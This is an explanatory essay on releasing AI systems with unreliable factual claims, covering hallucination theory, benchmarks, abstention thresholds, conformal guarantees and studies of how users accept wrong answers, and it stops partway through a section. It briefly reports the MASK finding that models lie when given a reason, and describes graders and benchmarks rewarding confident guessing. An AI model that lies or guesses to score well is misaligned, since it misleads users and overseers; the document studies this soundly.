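# Releasing research AI systems whose factual claims are not yet reliable

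## What is being released, and why its statements may be false

A research system is an AI system that a laboratory or university builds to study a method or capability, before offering it as a finished product. Many research systems answer questions or write reports, and they usually do so fluently long before anyone can trust their factual claims. Their makers then have to decide who may use them, for what, and when.

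OpenAI's WebGPT is an early and well-documented example. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes training GPT-3, the company's language model at the time, to search the web through a text-only browser, save passages from the pages it opened and write a paragraph-length answer with references. The training data included about 6,000 human demonstrations of the task and about 21,500 human comparisons of two answers. The strongest version wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one rated highest by a second model, which was trained on those comparisons. On questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, human judges preferred its answers to the demonstrators' own 56% of the time. Yet when the researchers asked whether you will succeed if you dream of doing something and make a wish, WebGPT answered that "you can make a wish come true by the power of thought", while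 GPT-3 without the browser had answered that it had no comment.

Nakano and colleagues chose that example to show a failure, and overall WebGPT stated fewer falsehoods than GPT-3. They worried that the remaining falsehoods would look credible, because references make an answer seem authoritative and people tend to defer to automated advice. Reliance means accepting a system's answer or acting on it; overreliance means doing so when the answer is wrong. To reduce overreliance, they proposed documenting the system's limits and doing more research. They also suggested limiting access to address a related problem, WebGPT's tendency to accept whatever a question assumes. Developers in their position can keep a system to themselves, which prevents its errors from misleading outsiders but also prevents outsiders from benefiting from it or finding its faults. Or they can open it to other people before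 they know how often those people will act on a wrong answer.

### What counts as a false statement

A factual claim is a statement about the world that evidence can, in principle, show to be true or false. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a set of 817 test questions built around common misconceptions, applies this standard literally. It counts "Libras have friendly personalities" as false because the claim holds only within astrology. Even a literal standard leaves some disagreement. An outside checker compared one true and one false reference answer for each of 100 questions and disagreed with the official marking on 7% of them, though Lin and colleagues suspect that some of those disagreements were the checker's mistakes.

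Factual reliability is how often a system's factual statements are true, for a stated set of questions and a stated way of using the system. Both affect the figure. WebGPT was about as accurate as its human demonstrators on the Reddit questions, but on TruthfulQA only 75% of its answers were true, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Lin and colleagues count "No comment" as truthful, so a system that gave no other reply would score perfectly but be useless. A reliability figure should therefore be reported with coverage, the share of questions the system attempts, and the selective error rate, the share of those attempts that are wrong.

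A false statement is not always a lie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition, under which a person lies if they tell someone else something they believe is false and intend the other person to believe it. Someone who sincerely reports that an enemy has weapons it does not have is mistaken, not lying. It is unclear whether language models have beliefs or intentions in this sense, so researchers have looked for substitutes. In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) call a system honest if it asserts only what it believes, and truthful if it rarely states falsehoods. They prefer standards for truthfulness because an outsider can check a statement against the world without first settling what the system believes.

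In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) try to measure lying. They treat a model's consistent answers to neutral questions as its belief, then give it a reason to say something else, and count a lie when it contradicts that belief. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were much more accurate and, if anything, less honest. Improving a model's knowledge therefore reduces its mistakes but not necessarily its lies, so developers have to test for the two separately.

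A model trained on last year's text may name an official who has since left office. If the user asked about today, the answer is false even if the original source was accurate. This counts against the model's factual reliability, which is separate from whether it deserves blame. Evans and colleagues would penalise only "negligent falsehoods", statements that AI systems of the time could feasibly have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. They would excuse a statement that all the information supported when the system made it. Contested opinions are not scored for factual reliability because there is no agreed answer to score them against, though a claim about who holds an opinion is still factual. Ren and colleagues left subjective and widely debated questions out of their benchmark.

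### How a language model comes to state falsehoods

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token given the text so far, selects one, adds it and repeats. Developers shape those probabilities in two stages. In pretraining, they fit the model to a very large body of text, so that it gives high probability to whatever tends to follow in such text. In post-training, they adjust it towards answers that people or automatic graders score well. Both stages favour true statements only indirectly, to the extent that the training text contains them and the graders notice errors.

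A model that reproduces its training text well will also reproduce false statements that are common in that text. Lin and colleagues call these imitative falsehoods, because the training objective rewards them. When the researchers asked GPT-3 what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version gave a true but unhelpful reply about glass reflecting light, while the largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. A non-imitative falsehood comes from failing to meet the training objective. For example, GPT-3 gave 14,812 as the product of 1,241 and 123, which is actually 152,643, because it had not learned multiplication well enough from its examples.

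Larger models should therefore get better at the arithmetic and worse on the superstition, and in 2021 the largest models were generally the least truthful on TruthfulQA. Ren and colleagues note that this trend has since reversed in still larger models. Lin and colleagues had recommended training towards goals other than imitating web text, and developers have since done a great deal of that, but it is unclear how much of the reversal this explains.

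Hallucination, a false or unfounded statement that a model presents as fact, has been harder to reduce. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. They explain hallucination separately for each stage of training.

The part about pretraining is a theorem, and it holds even if the training text contains no errors. Divide all plausible texts into a valid set V and an erroneous set E. Now set the model a test: half the items are valid texts from the training distribution, half are errors picked at random, and the model passes as valid any text to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of erroneous texts. Call the share of items it misjudges the misclassification rate. Then

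error rate when generating ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones, as with birthdays, where each person has one correct date and 364 incorrect ones. The term δ measures how much the model's probabilities differ from those of the training text on the items it classifies as valid, and pretraining tends to make it small. Intuitively, if the model would classify an error as valid, it gives that error appreciable probability and so will sometimes produce it.

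Models rarely misclassify spelling or grammar, which follow patterns they can learn, but birthdays follow no pattern. Kalai and colleagues show that, in a simplified setting, the hallucination rate after pretraining should be at least the fraction of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should invent dates for at least 20% of birthdays. Models make few errors about national capitals, which appear many times.

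Post-training could remove many of these errors by teaching the model to abstain, for instance by saying "I don't know". Most benchmarks discourage this because they award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Even a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. A model that always guesses therefore ranks above an equally knowledgeable model that abstains when unsure. If benchmarks deducted a point for each wrong answer, guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeded 50%.

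In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) surveyed popular benchmarks and found that the vast majority grade in this all-or-nothing way. They also tested a simple remedy on four leading models, asking each question twice and abstaining if the two answers disagreed. This reduced both wrong and right answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. These findings are good evidence that the incentive exists, but they don't establish how much it contributes to hallucination in any released model. OpenAI's plain-language summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, acknowledges that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". Human graders probably create a similar incentive. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), people who rate answers often prefer confident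 ones to hedged ones, and models trained on those ratings learn the same preference.

The argument also makes the two kinds of falsehood harder to tell apart. An invented birthday begins as a failure to match the training text, but once graders reward the guess, the training objective favours it.

In retrieval, a system searches for documents and adds them to the text it works from. This supplies facts that the model never learned or that have changed since its training. Citations let a reader check an answer against its source, which is far easier than checking a claim with no source. A cited answer can still be false, because the source may be wrong or the model may misreport it. Nakano and colleagues found that most of WebGPT's non-imitative errors were mistakes in paraphrasing or combining what it had read. They also warned that their training method rewarded references that raters would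 find convincing, whether or not those references reflected the evidence fairly.

### The forms of release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts releases into six levels, from fully closed, where nobody outside the developer has access, to fully open, where anyone can download every component. Between those ends, developers can run a controlled user study, in which recruited, consenting people use the system under conditions researchers set and observe, or grant limited access, to chosen people, for chosen uses or in restricted form. A public preview opens an unfinished system to everyone under a label such as "demo", "beta" or "research preview". A programming interface, or API, lets other firms' software send requests to the model. Weights are the numbers that training produces and that make up the model; anyone who has them and enough hardware can run it.

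| Form of release | What the developer can observe | What it can change | What it can take back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff only | Every question and answer, and colleagues' own reports | Anything, at any time | The whole system |
| Paid participants | Every session, and what people believed before and after | The system, the tasks and the instructions | Access; it can also tell participants which answers were false |
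| Invited testers | Logs from known people, plus their reports | The system and the permitted uses | Any tester's access |
| Waiting list | Logs from account holders it did not pick | The system and the pace of admission | Single accounts, or all of them |
| Public preview | Logs from strangers, rarely what they did with an answer | The system, for everyone at once | The service, but not answers that users have copied elsewhere |
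| Programming interface | Requests from other firms' software, seldom the person behind them | The model and usage limits, but not the warnings a customer displays | A customer's access |
| Downloadable weights | Almost nothing | Later versions only | Nothing that people have already downloaded |

The order is approximate, because an interface open to ten vetted firms may reach fewer people than a popular preview. Logs record the system's answers, but someone still has to check whether those answers are true.

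If a developer offers a model through a programming interface or a more restricted form of release, the model stays on servers the developer controls, and a correction reaches every user. Releasing the weights ends that control. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) lists keeping the same version permanently as a benefit of running a model locally, but this also means the developer cannot repair a faulty copy. Hardware costs somewhat limit who can run released models. The paper estimates that running the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 required at least $200,000 worth of graphics processors, although smaller models run on a personal computer and hosting firms rent out access to large ones.

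Restricting downloads to approved people is unreliable, because recipients can pass the files on. Solaiman gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose makers planned to offer it on a server first and release the weights later. The weights leaked after 12 days. OpenAI had more success in 2019 with GPT-2, a forerunner of GPT-3, which it published in four sizes over nine months while it and outside partners studied the risks. In a staged release like this one, the developer widens access in steps and uses the evidence from each step to decide on the next. A release is only staged in this sense if its schedule allows time to gather that evidence, which Solaiman estimates takes at least weeks and sometimes years.

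### Products as well as prototypes

In late 2026, more than a billion people use AI. The leading models are far better than anything available when OpenAI built WebGPT, but they still make false statements. When Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, all three answered incorrectly. ChatGPT's answer was "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude's was the name of an investment fund, and DeepSeek's was "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

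Such errors are concentrated in subjects that the training text rarely covers. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests models on concepts that do not exist and finds that they behave much the same way with rare ones. Medicine and law have many rare terms, and people turn to a model in these fields because they lack the expertise to check its answers. A finished product can therefore be reliable on capital cities but unreliable on an uncommon disease, and its maker faces the same choice about each new use that a laboratory faces about a prototype.

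## How often the system is wrong, and what declining to answer changes

Before releasing a research system, a developer needs to know how often it will be wrong on users' questions. Published benchmark scores rarely show this, because they come from different questions and often from a different version of the system. The developer has to run its own test, and much of the difficulty is deciding what to ask and what to count as an error.

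### Choosing the questions and counting the errors

Test questions should resemble the ones users will ask, in wording as well as subject. Before the US midterm elections, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI products, and the researchers took their questions word for word from Google's top autocomplete suggestions (Gardner, 2026, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*).

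From February 2026, reporters at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact wrote a neutral question about each claim they were checking and put it to Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT just before publishing their article. This is a hard test, because a false claim is already circulating and the correction may not be online yet. It suits a system meant for checking news, but the same system would probably make fewer errors on everyday questions.

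Averages can hide a group of users for whom the system works badly. In Gardner's results, 32% of the voting questions asked in Spanish got a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions asked in English. Developers should therefore test each language and each risky subject separately, with enough questions in each to support a conclusion.

Most answers contain several claims, so a checker has to separate them and compare each one with evidence. When Full Fact asked whether Prince William had challenged the mayor of London over the city's priorities, one Gemini model correctly replied that there were no such reports. It then added, falsely, that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs, an error that someone checking only the reply to the question would have missed.

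Counting errors by claim gives a much lower rate than counting them by answer. If each claim independently has a 2% chance of being false, about 18% of ten-claim reports will contain at least one error. A system can also lower its error rate per claim by padding its answers with obvious truths. Reporting both rates is safer.

Neither rate measures omissions, and an answer can leave out an important condition even when every claim in it is true. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), an article by the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on one coding benchmark, where it was more likely to omit key facts. To catch omissions, the checker needs a list, written before the test, of what a complete answer must contain.

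Errors also differ in how much harm they do. States United's *AI and Elections* points out that US registration deadlines and polling places vary by state, county or precinct, so an answer for the wrong state or year can make someone miss a deadline or go to the wrong place. Gardner reports that in an October sample of answers about how to vote, 13.9% included an outdated or inaccurate claim, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

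A developer can decide in advance which errors count as serious. Giving each kind of error a weight and adding them up makes it easy to compare versions, but a fall in trivial errors can then hide a rise in dangerous ones. A release rule should therefore probably set a separate limit on serious errors.

### Plausible, supported and true

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind research system that answered questions and quoted passages from the web as evidence. GopherCite sent each question to Google Search and used the resulting pages to write up to 64 candidate answers, each with a quotation. The software forced every quotation to match its source word for word. As in WebGPT, a second model, called a reward model, picked the best candidate. It had learned from about 33,000 rated pairs of answers.

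Human raters judged whether each answer was plausible, meaning a reasonable and relevant reply if someone had asked the question in conversation. They also judged whether it was supported, meaning that the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true.

An answer can be plausible but unsupported by its quotation, or supported but unresponsive to the question. When asked on what day the pubs ran dry in a poem about a rugby match, GopherCite gave a plausible, precise date, but the lyrics it quoted contained no date. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, it replied that they are the only fruit that wear their seeds on the outside. The quotation supported that statement, but the statement didn't answer the question.

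Menick and colleagues tested the system on two filtered sets of questions. The first came from Natural Questions, a collection of factual queries. After removing questions that overlapped with the training data, they had 307 and reported results for the 115 on which raters had judged an answer from every system compared. The second set came from the Reddit forum that Nakano and colleagues had used for WebGPT. Menick's team kept only questions whose top-rated human reply included a link and was neither very long nor very short, drew 150 of these at random, and reported results for 121.

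Raters judged answers from GopherCite's best versions to be both plausible and supported 80% of the time on the factual questions and 67% of the time on the Reddit ones. The samples were small, so the 90% confidence intervals extended about six and seven percentage points either side, respectively. Choosing among many candidate answers made a large difference on the factual questions, where the same model's first attempt passed only 50% of the time. Even reference answers with evidence chosen by people passed only 84% of the time.

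These results were good for their time, but they do not show that 80% of GopherCite's answers were right. For one thing, the Reddit questions left after filtering were better posed and easier to answer with supporting evidence than usual, as Menick and colleagues acknowledge.

On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, raters judged 59% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported. When raters instead compared the answers with the benchmark's lists of correct and incorrect ones, only 22.2% were both truthful and informative. The underlying language model scored 21.2% on this measure when it answered without quotations.

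GopherCite scored lower than its underlying model on TruthfulQA for truthfulness alone, at 22.4% against 31.0%. The gap comes from noncommittal replies, which the benchmark counts as truthful. These replies made up almost ten points of the underlying model's score, but almost none of the score for GopherCite, which its makers had trained to always give a direct answer.

GopherCite sometimes supported a false answer with a genuine quotation. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. The raters accepted both quotations as support, although their comments suggest they knew the claims were not literally true.

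Menick and colleagues identify a deeper cause of error than careless rating, which is that a true answer may have no source to quote. A system that must quote its evidence cannot support the answer that Red Bull doesn't make wings grow if no web page says so. GopherCite did correctly answer that people use all of their brain, because articles debunk the ten-percent myth. Requiring citations therefore helps least when nobody has written the truth down.

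Newer systems also make false claims that their cited sources support. The Gemini model that wrongly described the King's interventions gave links as evidence, and Full Fact found that the links led to the kind of fake news articles it often debunks. Measuring whether claims match their cited sources is useful, but a developer should call the result a support rate. Finding out how often the answers are true requires checking them against evidence that the system did not choose.

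### Declining to answer

Menick and colleagues also let GopherCite decline to answer. It replied "I don't know" when the reward model's score for its best candidate answer fell below a fixed threshold.

This trade-off can be written down exactly. Suppose a system gives its answer to each test question x a confidence score s(x), and answers only if s(x) is at least some threshold t. Then

coverage(t) = questions with s(x) ≥ t ÷ all questions

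selective error rate(t) = wrong answers with s(x) ≥ t ÷ questions with s(x) ≥ t

Suppose a system declines to answer when its answer's score falls below a threshold t. Its coverage is the share of questions it answers, and its selective error rate is the share of those answers that are wrong. Multiplying the two gives the share of all questions that receive a wrong answer. Raising t never increases coverage, but whether it lowers the selective error rate depends on how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones. If the score were random, the system would answer fewer questions and its answers would be wrong just as often. GopherCite's reward model separated right answers from wrong ones better than the language model's own probability for its answer did.

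When the threshold for answering was set so that GopherCite attempted 70% of the questions, the share of its answers that were plausible and supported rose from 80% to about 90% on the factual set, and from 67% to about 80% on the Reddit set. For every 100 factual questions, it gave 63 good answers and 7 bad ones, instead of 80 good and 20 bad. Declining the other 30 questions removed 13 bad answers but also 17 good ones. For every 100 Reddit questions, declining 30 removed 19 bad answers and 11 good ones.

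Whether that is a good exchange depends on what users do when they get no answer. If they look up a reliable source instead, they spend a little more time to replace the 17 good answers they lost. If they have nowhere else to look, or turn to a worse system, the loss is larger. An evaluation that reports only the selective error rate leaves out this loss.

The 90% figure is rough because it rests on only about 80 attempted questions. If a developer tries many thresholds on its test questions and keeps the best one, the result will be too optimistic, partly because of luck. The developer should choose the threshold on one set of questions and measure the error rate on another.

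Flaws in the score also limit which errors a threshold can catch. GopherCite's score predicted which answers raters would approve, and raters had approved the Red Bull answer, so a higher threshold would not reliably have stopped that kind of mistake.

### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

GopherCite's threshold improved its results on the test questions but didn't guarantee similar results on new ones. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, showed how to provide a guarantee for new questions by adapting conformal prediction, an established statistical technique. Their method deletes doubtful claims from an answer and keeps the rest, so the answer can still be useful when some details are uncertain.

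The developer runs the system on n calibration questions, splits the answers into claims, gives each claim a confidence score and has people mark each claim true or false. For each answer, it then records the highest score given to a false claim. Deleting every claim at or below that score would have left only true ones. If an answer has no false claims, the developer records the lowest possible value.

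Next, the developer sorts these n values from lowest to highest. For a tolerated failure rate of α, the cutoff is the value in position (n + 1)(1 − α), with the position rounded up to a whole number. With 99 calibration questions and a tolerated failure rate of 10%, the cutoff is the 90th value. From then on, the system deletes every claim that scores at or below the cutoff.

With at least 90% probability, everything left in the answer to a new question will then be true. The new answer also has a highest-scoring false claim, though nobody has identified it. If the new question comes from the same population as the calibration questions, that claim's score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions among the other 99 values. Only ten of those positions are above the cutoff. The guarantee holds for any language model and any score, although a poor score makes the system delete more.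 In Mohri and Hashimoto's experiments, the method could guarantee correctness rates of 80% to 90% while keeping most of the original text.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that shuffling the calibration questions together with the new one would not change any of the probabilities. Questions drawn at random from one stable stream satisfy this assumption, but releasing the system can easily break it. New users may ask about subjects that the calibration questions did not cover, or events may make last month's true answers false. Updating the model also breaks the assumption, because the new scores are no longer comparable with those from calibration.

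Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only the average failure rate over all questions. Suppose that 90% of questions are easy and 5% of their answers contain an error, while the other 10% are about rare diseases and 55% of their answers contain one. The overall failure rate is 10%, as promised, but patients with rare diseases would be badly served. A developer can calibrate separately for each subject, but must then collect and mark questions for each.

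The guarantee also covers only what people marked as true. If they accept a false claim that has support during calibration, the method will treat similar false claims as safe. An empty answer contains no false claims, so a developer also needs to report how much text remains after the deletions.

### Reading a published hallucination rate

Published figures also mix errors and abstentions, and some are easy to misread. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health and other fields. An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative publications, and the researchers filtered them to keep the set difficult for leading models. Each question has one short answer, such as a name or a number. The tested model has no search tool and is told to answer only if it is confident. A grading model marks each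 response correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

Write c, p, i and a for the numbers of questions in those four groups. The benchmark defines

accuracy = c ÷ (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i ÷ (p + i + a)

The second formula leaves out every question that the model answered correctly. A hallucination rate of 59% therefore means that the model gave a wrong answer to 59% of the remaining questions, and abstained or was partly right on the rest. It does not mean that 59% of all the model's answers are false.

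The share of all questions that the model gets wrong is i ÷ (c + p + i + a). Since 1 − accuracy equals (p + i + a) ÷ (c + p + i + a), this works out as

overall error rate = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate

Two hypothetical models show how much accuracy matters. For simplicity, neither gives partially correct answers. The benchmark's main measure is the net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones.

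| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 40% |
| Hallucination rate | 59% | 4% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | 17.7% | 2.4% |
| Coverage | 87.7% | 42.4% |
| Selective error rate | 20.2% | 5.7% |
| Net score | 52.3 | 37.6 |

Model A's hallucination rate is about fifteen times Model B's, but its overall error rate is only about seven times as high, because it answers more questions correctly and so has fewer left to get wrong. If Model A's accuracy were 95% and its hallucination rate stayed at 59%, it would be wrong on 3% of questions.

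The net score ranks Model A first because it subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one. If the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about twice the credit for a right one, Model B is the better choice. A developer releasing a medical system would probably set the penalty well above that. On a separate legal benchmark, work that contains a material hallucination receives no credit, even if it meets every other criterion, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page.

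Leading models now differ widely in how often they guess. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis measured hallucination rates of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort, which lets a model reason for longer. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), from late October, reported rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort and 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort. Artificial Analysis' lowest listed rates are 4%, for Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. LFM3-1.7B, a far smaller model, is next at 8%. Even a model that knows very little can do well on this measure by abstaining whenever it is unsure.

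Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67, with 79% accuracy. The difference between the two is the share of all questions it answered wrongly, about 12%. That is more than half of the 21% it did not get right, so its hallucination rate must be close to GPT-6.2 Astra's. It leads because it answers more questions correctly, but it still gives wrong answers to many of the rest instead of declining.

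Models have improved quickly on this benchmark. In November 2025, only three of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested scored above zero, and the best reached 4.8. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. The best score is now 67 despite this change, though scores from before and after it are not comparable.

These percentages don't predict how often a finished product will be wrong, because the questions are hard by design and many products can search the web. The benchmark is more useful for choosing a model to build on, since it shows which models tend to guess instead of declining to answer.

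### What a test without errors proves

Suppose a developer runs its own test, checks 300 answers and finds no serious error. The true rate of serious errors could still be above zero. If it is r, and the answers are independent, the chance of seeing none in n answers is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of r at which that chance falls to 5%:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If 300 answers are checked and none contains a serious error, the 95% upper confidence bound on the serious error rate is 0.99%. At any higher rate, a sample of that size would contain at least one serious error more than 95% of the time. Dividing three by the number of answers is a good approximation of the bound, so 30 answers with no serious errors give a bound near 10%, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

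An upper bound of 1% on the rate of serious errors may be reassuring for a trial with fifty researchers, but it allows nearly 10,000 serious errors a week in a public service that gives a million answers in that time. The size of the test should therefore depend on how many people will use the system and how bad a serious error would be. If the developer had found one serious error in 300, the bound would have been about 1.6%, so a single failure doesn't overturn the result.

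The calculation assumes that the 300 questions are a random sample of what users will ask. Asking 30 questions ten times each is not equivalent to asking 300 different questions, because a system that handles a question well once will usually do so again. The calculation also assumes that the checkers notice every serious error. If they catch only 80%, the bound rises to about 1.2%.

A developer that fixes the errors found in a test needs new questions for the next test. Rerunning the same questions will probably show no errors, but they are no longer a fair sample because the developer adjusted the system to pass them.

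### Testing the system that people will use

These calculations describe the system the developer tested and may not apply if the developer releases a different one. Recent tests of commercial chatbots have led to disputes over this issue.

In the first five months of its trial, Full Fact identified 39 major errors. Most concerned pictures or videos, such as an AI-generated image of a damaged aircraft window that several models called real. The charity did not give the total number of questions, so the figure is not an error rate. Several of the 39 entries cover more than one model, so there were more than 39 wrong answers.

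The companies objected mainly that Full Fact had accessed their models through programming interfaces. OpenAI said this was not how consumers typically experience ChatGPT, and that giving the model links to social media posts, instead of the underlying images and videos, affected the results. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date and that, when it put the same claims to the Gemini website, "they were consistently debunked".

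Both companies have a point, since a consumer product may add instructions, search and safety filters that a bare model lacks. But Google ran its check after Full Fact had contacted it, when many of the charity's corrections were probably online, and the charity had already seen models change their answers by drawing on its published articles. Google's result therefore does not show how its website would have answered when the false claims were new. Full Fact said it had sampled three Gemini models, including one from the newest generation, because it could not tell which version people were using in apps or online.

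A similar argument followed the voting study. Gardner reported that Anthropic's Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to one in three voting questions, Microsoft's Copilot to one in four and ChatGPT to one in ten. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026), NPR reported Anthropic's response that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it had obtained comparable results on the web interface. Testing the product itself is a better reply than arguing about how similar the two interfaces should be.

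A developer can test its system through the same app or website that its users will see, with the same instructions, search tool and filters switched on. Outsiders often have to guess which version the public is using. The developer should also record the model version and the effort setting. On AA-Omniscience, Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate was 11% at high effort and 4% at medium, and a developer might change that setting just to save money.

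Updates can matter even more. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's hallucination rate on the benchmark's older question set had fallen from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra. An update can also make a system worse, and the developer will not know whether the new version is better or worse until it has tested it on fresh questions.

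## Whether users notice the errors

A wrong answer does little harm if the person reading it notices the mistake. The risk of releasing a system therefore depends on how often users accept its wrong answers, as well as on how many wrong answers it gives:

share of answers that mislead users = error rate × acceptance rate for wrong answers

Suppose a system is wrong on 20% of questions and users accept half of its wrong answers, so it misleads them on 10% of questions. An improved version is wrong on only 12%, but it writes more convincingly and users accept 90% of its errors, so it misleads them slightly more often, on 10.8% of questions.

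Nakano and colleagues worried that users might miss WebGPT's errors, both because it cites sources and because of automation bias, the tendency to defer to automated advice. They were most concerned about questions unlike those it was trained on, where it could make more mistakes than a person would.

The WebGPT paper did not measure how often readers accepted the model's false statements. It reports that paid raters struggled to spot subtle hallucinations, which is why it did not directly test whether WebGPT hallucinated less than GPT-3. Ordinary readers, who have no instructions to look for errors, would probably do no better.

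### How often people accept a wrong answer

For *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer three factual or mathematical questions each. ChatGPT's first reply was wrong 13 times, and in nine of those cases the participant submitted the wrong answer. Their confidence in those nine answers averaged 6.15 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.97 when they had agreed with a correct reply. Thirteen cases are too few for a reliable rate, but they suggested what to test on a larger group.

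The main experiment had 308 participants, all US adults. The researchers registered their design and analysis plan before collecting data. Each participant answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, using advice from "Theta", a fictional AI prototype. The researchers had prepared Theta's replies in advance with ChatGPT and the search engine Perplexity, and made half of them wrong without telling the participants. Some replies came with an explanation, some with links to three sources, some with both and some with neither. Participants could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to search the web.

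| What came with the answer | Participants who accepted it when it was right | Participants who accepted it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. When people saw sources without an explanation, they accepted more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones. Chatbots that search the web usually give both, and people who saw both accepted wrong answers almost as often as when they saw only the answer.

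The acceptance rates are high partly because Kim and colleagues used only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly without help. Many participants would therefore have chosen the wrong answer anyway, so 78% overstates how many of them Theta misled. The wrong answers also sounded more plausible than the right ones, which is why people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones when the answer came with nothing else. The differences between the rows are more informative than the rates themselves.

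Whether a developer should add explanations to sources depends partly on how accurate its system is. With two possible answers, anyone who rejects a wrong one ends up with the right one. If the system is right on a share p of questions, the percentage of users' final answers that are correct is

sources only: 73.4p + 31.8(1 − p)

explanation and sources: 79.9p + 23.1(1 − p)

The two are equal when p is about 57%. For a system that is right 90% of the time, adding explanations raises the percentage of correct final answers from 69% to 74%, but it also raises the percentage of questions on which users accept a wrong answer from 6.8% to 7.7%. That trade-off may be worthwhile for trivia but not for drug doses. The calculation assumes that people would treat a more accurate system as they treated Theta, which the experiment did not test.

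### What people do with sources

Links to sources can only help users notice errors if they read the sources. In the experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link, and when Theta provided links, participants opened at least one only 26% of the time. In the earlier sessions, where a researcher watched over a video call, the figure was 64%. People probably check more when they know someone is watching, so a supervised study may overestimate how much users will check after release.

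When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a link gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. Careful people may be more likely to open links, so the links may not explain the whole difference. People who opened a relevant source still submitted the wrong answer nearly two-thirds of the time.

When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding sources also raised participants' average confidence in their own final answers from 4.92 to 5.43 out of seven, although 68% of those final answers were wrong. Several participants wrote that the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible, and 29 said they had rejected answers for lacking sources.

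Nakano and colleagues were therefore right that citations lend an answer authority, but in this experiment citations still reduced the number of errors people accepted. The sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so the result may not hold for a system that cites unreliable pages. Full Fact found a Gemini model linking to fake news articles, where a reader who opened the links would have found the false claim confirmed.

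Three of Theta's twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves, so a reader could detect the error without consulting another source. For example, when asked whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, Theta answered yes but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would put only about half of South Americans there. Participants accepted 70% of the wrong answers with self-contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent explanations.

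The contradictions arose by chance on three questions, so those questions may explain some of the gap. Kim and colleagues suggest detecting contradictions automatically and highlighting them for the reader. If better models contradict themselves less often, readers will lack this clue to the errors that remain.

### How confident an answer sounds

Readers also judge an answer by its tone and length. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Across two experiments, 301 people read the answers and explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. Participants did not see the model's confidence, which came from the probabilities it computed.

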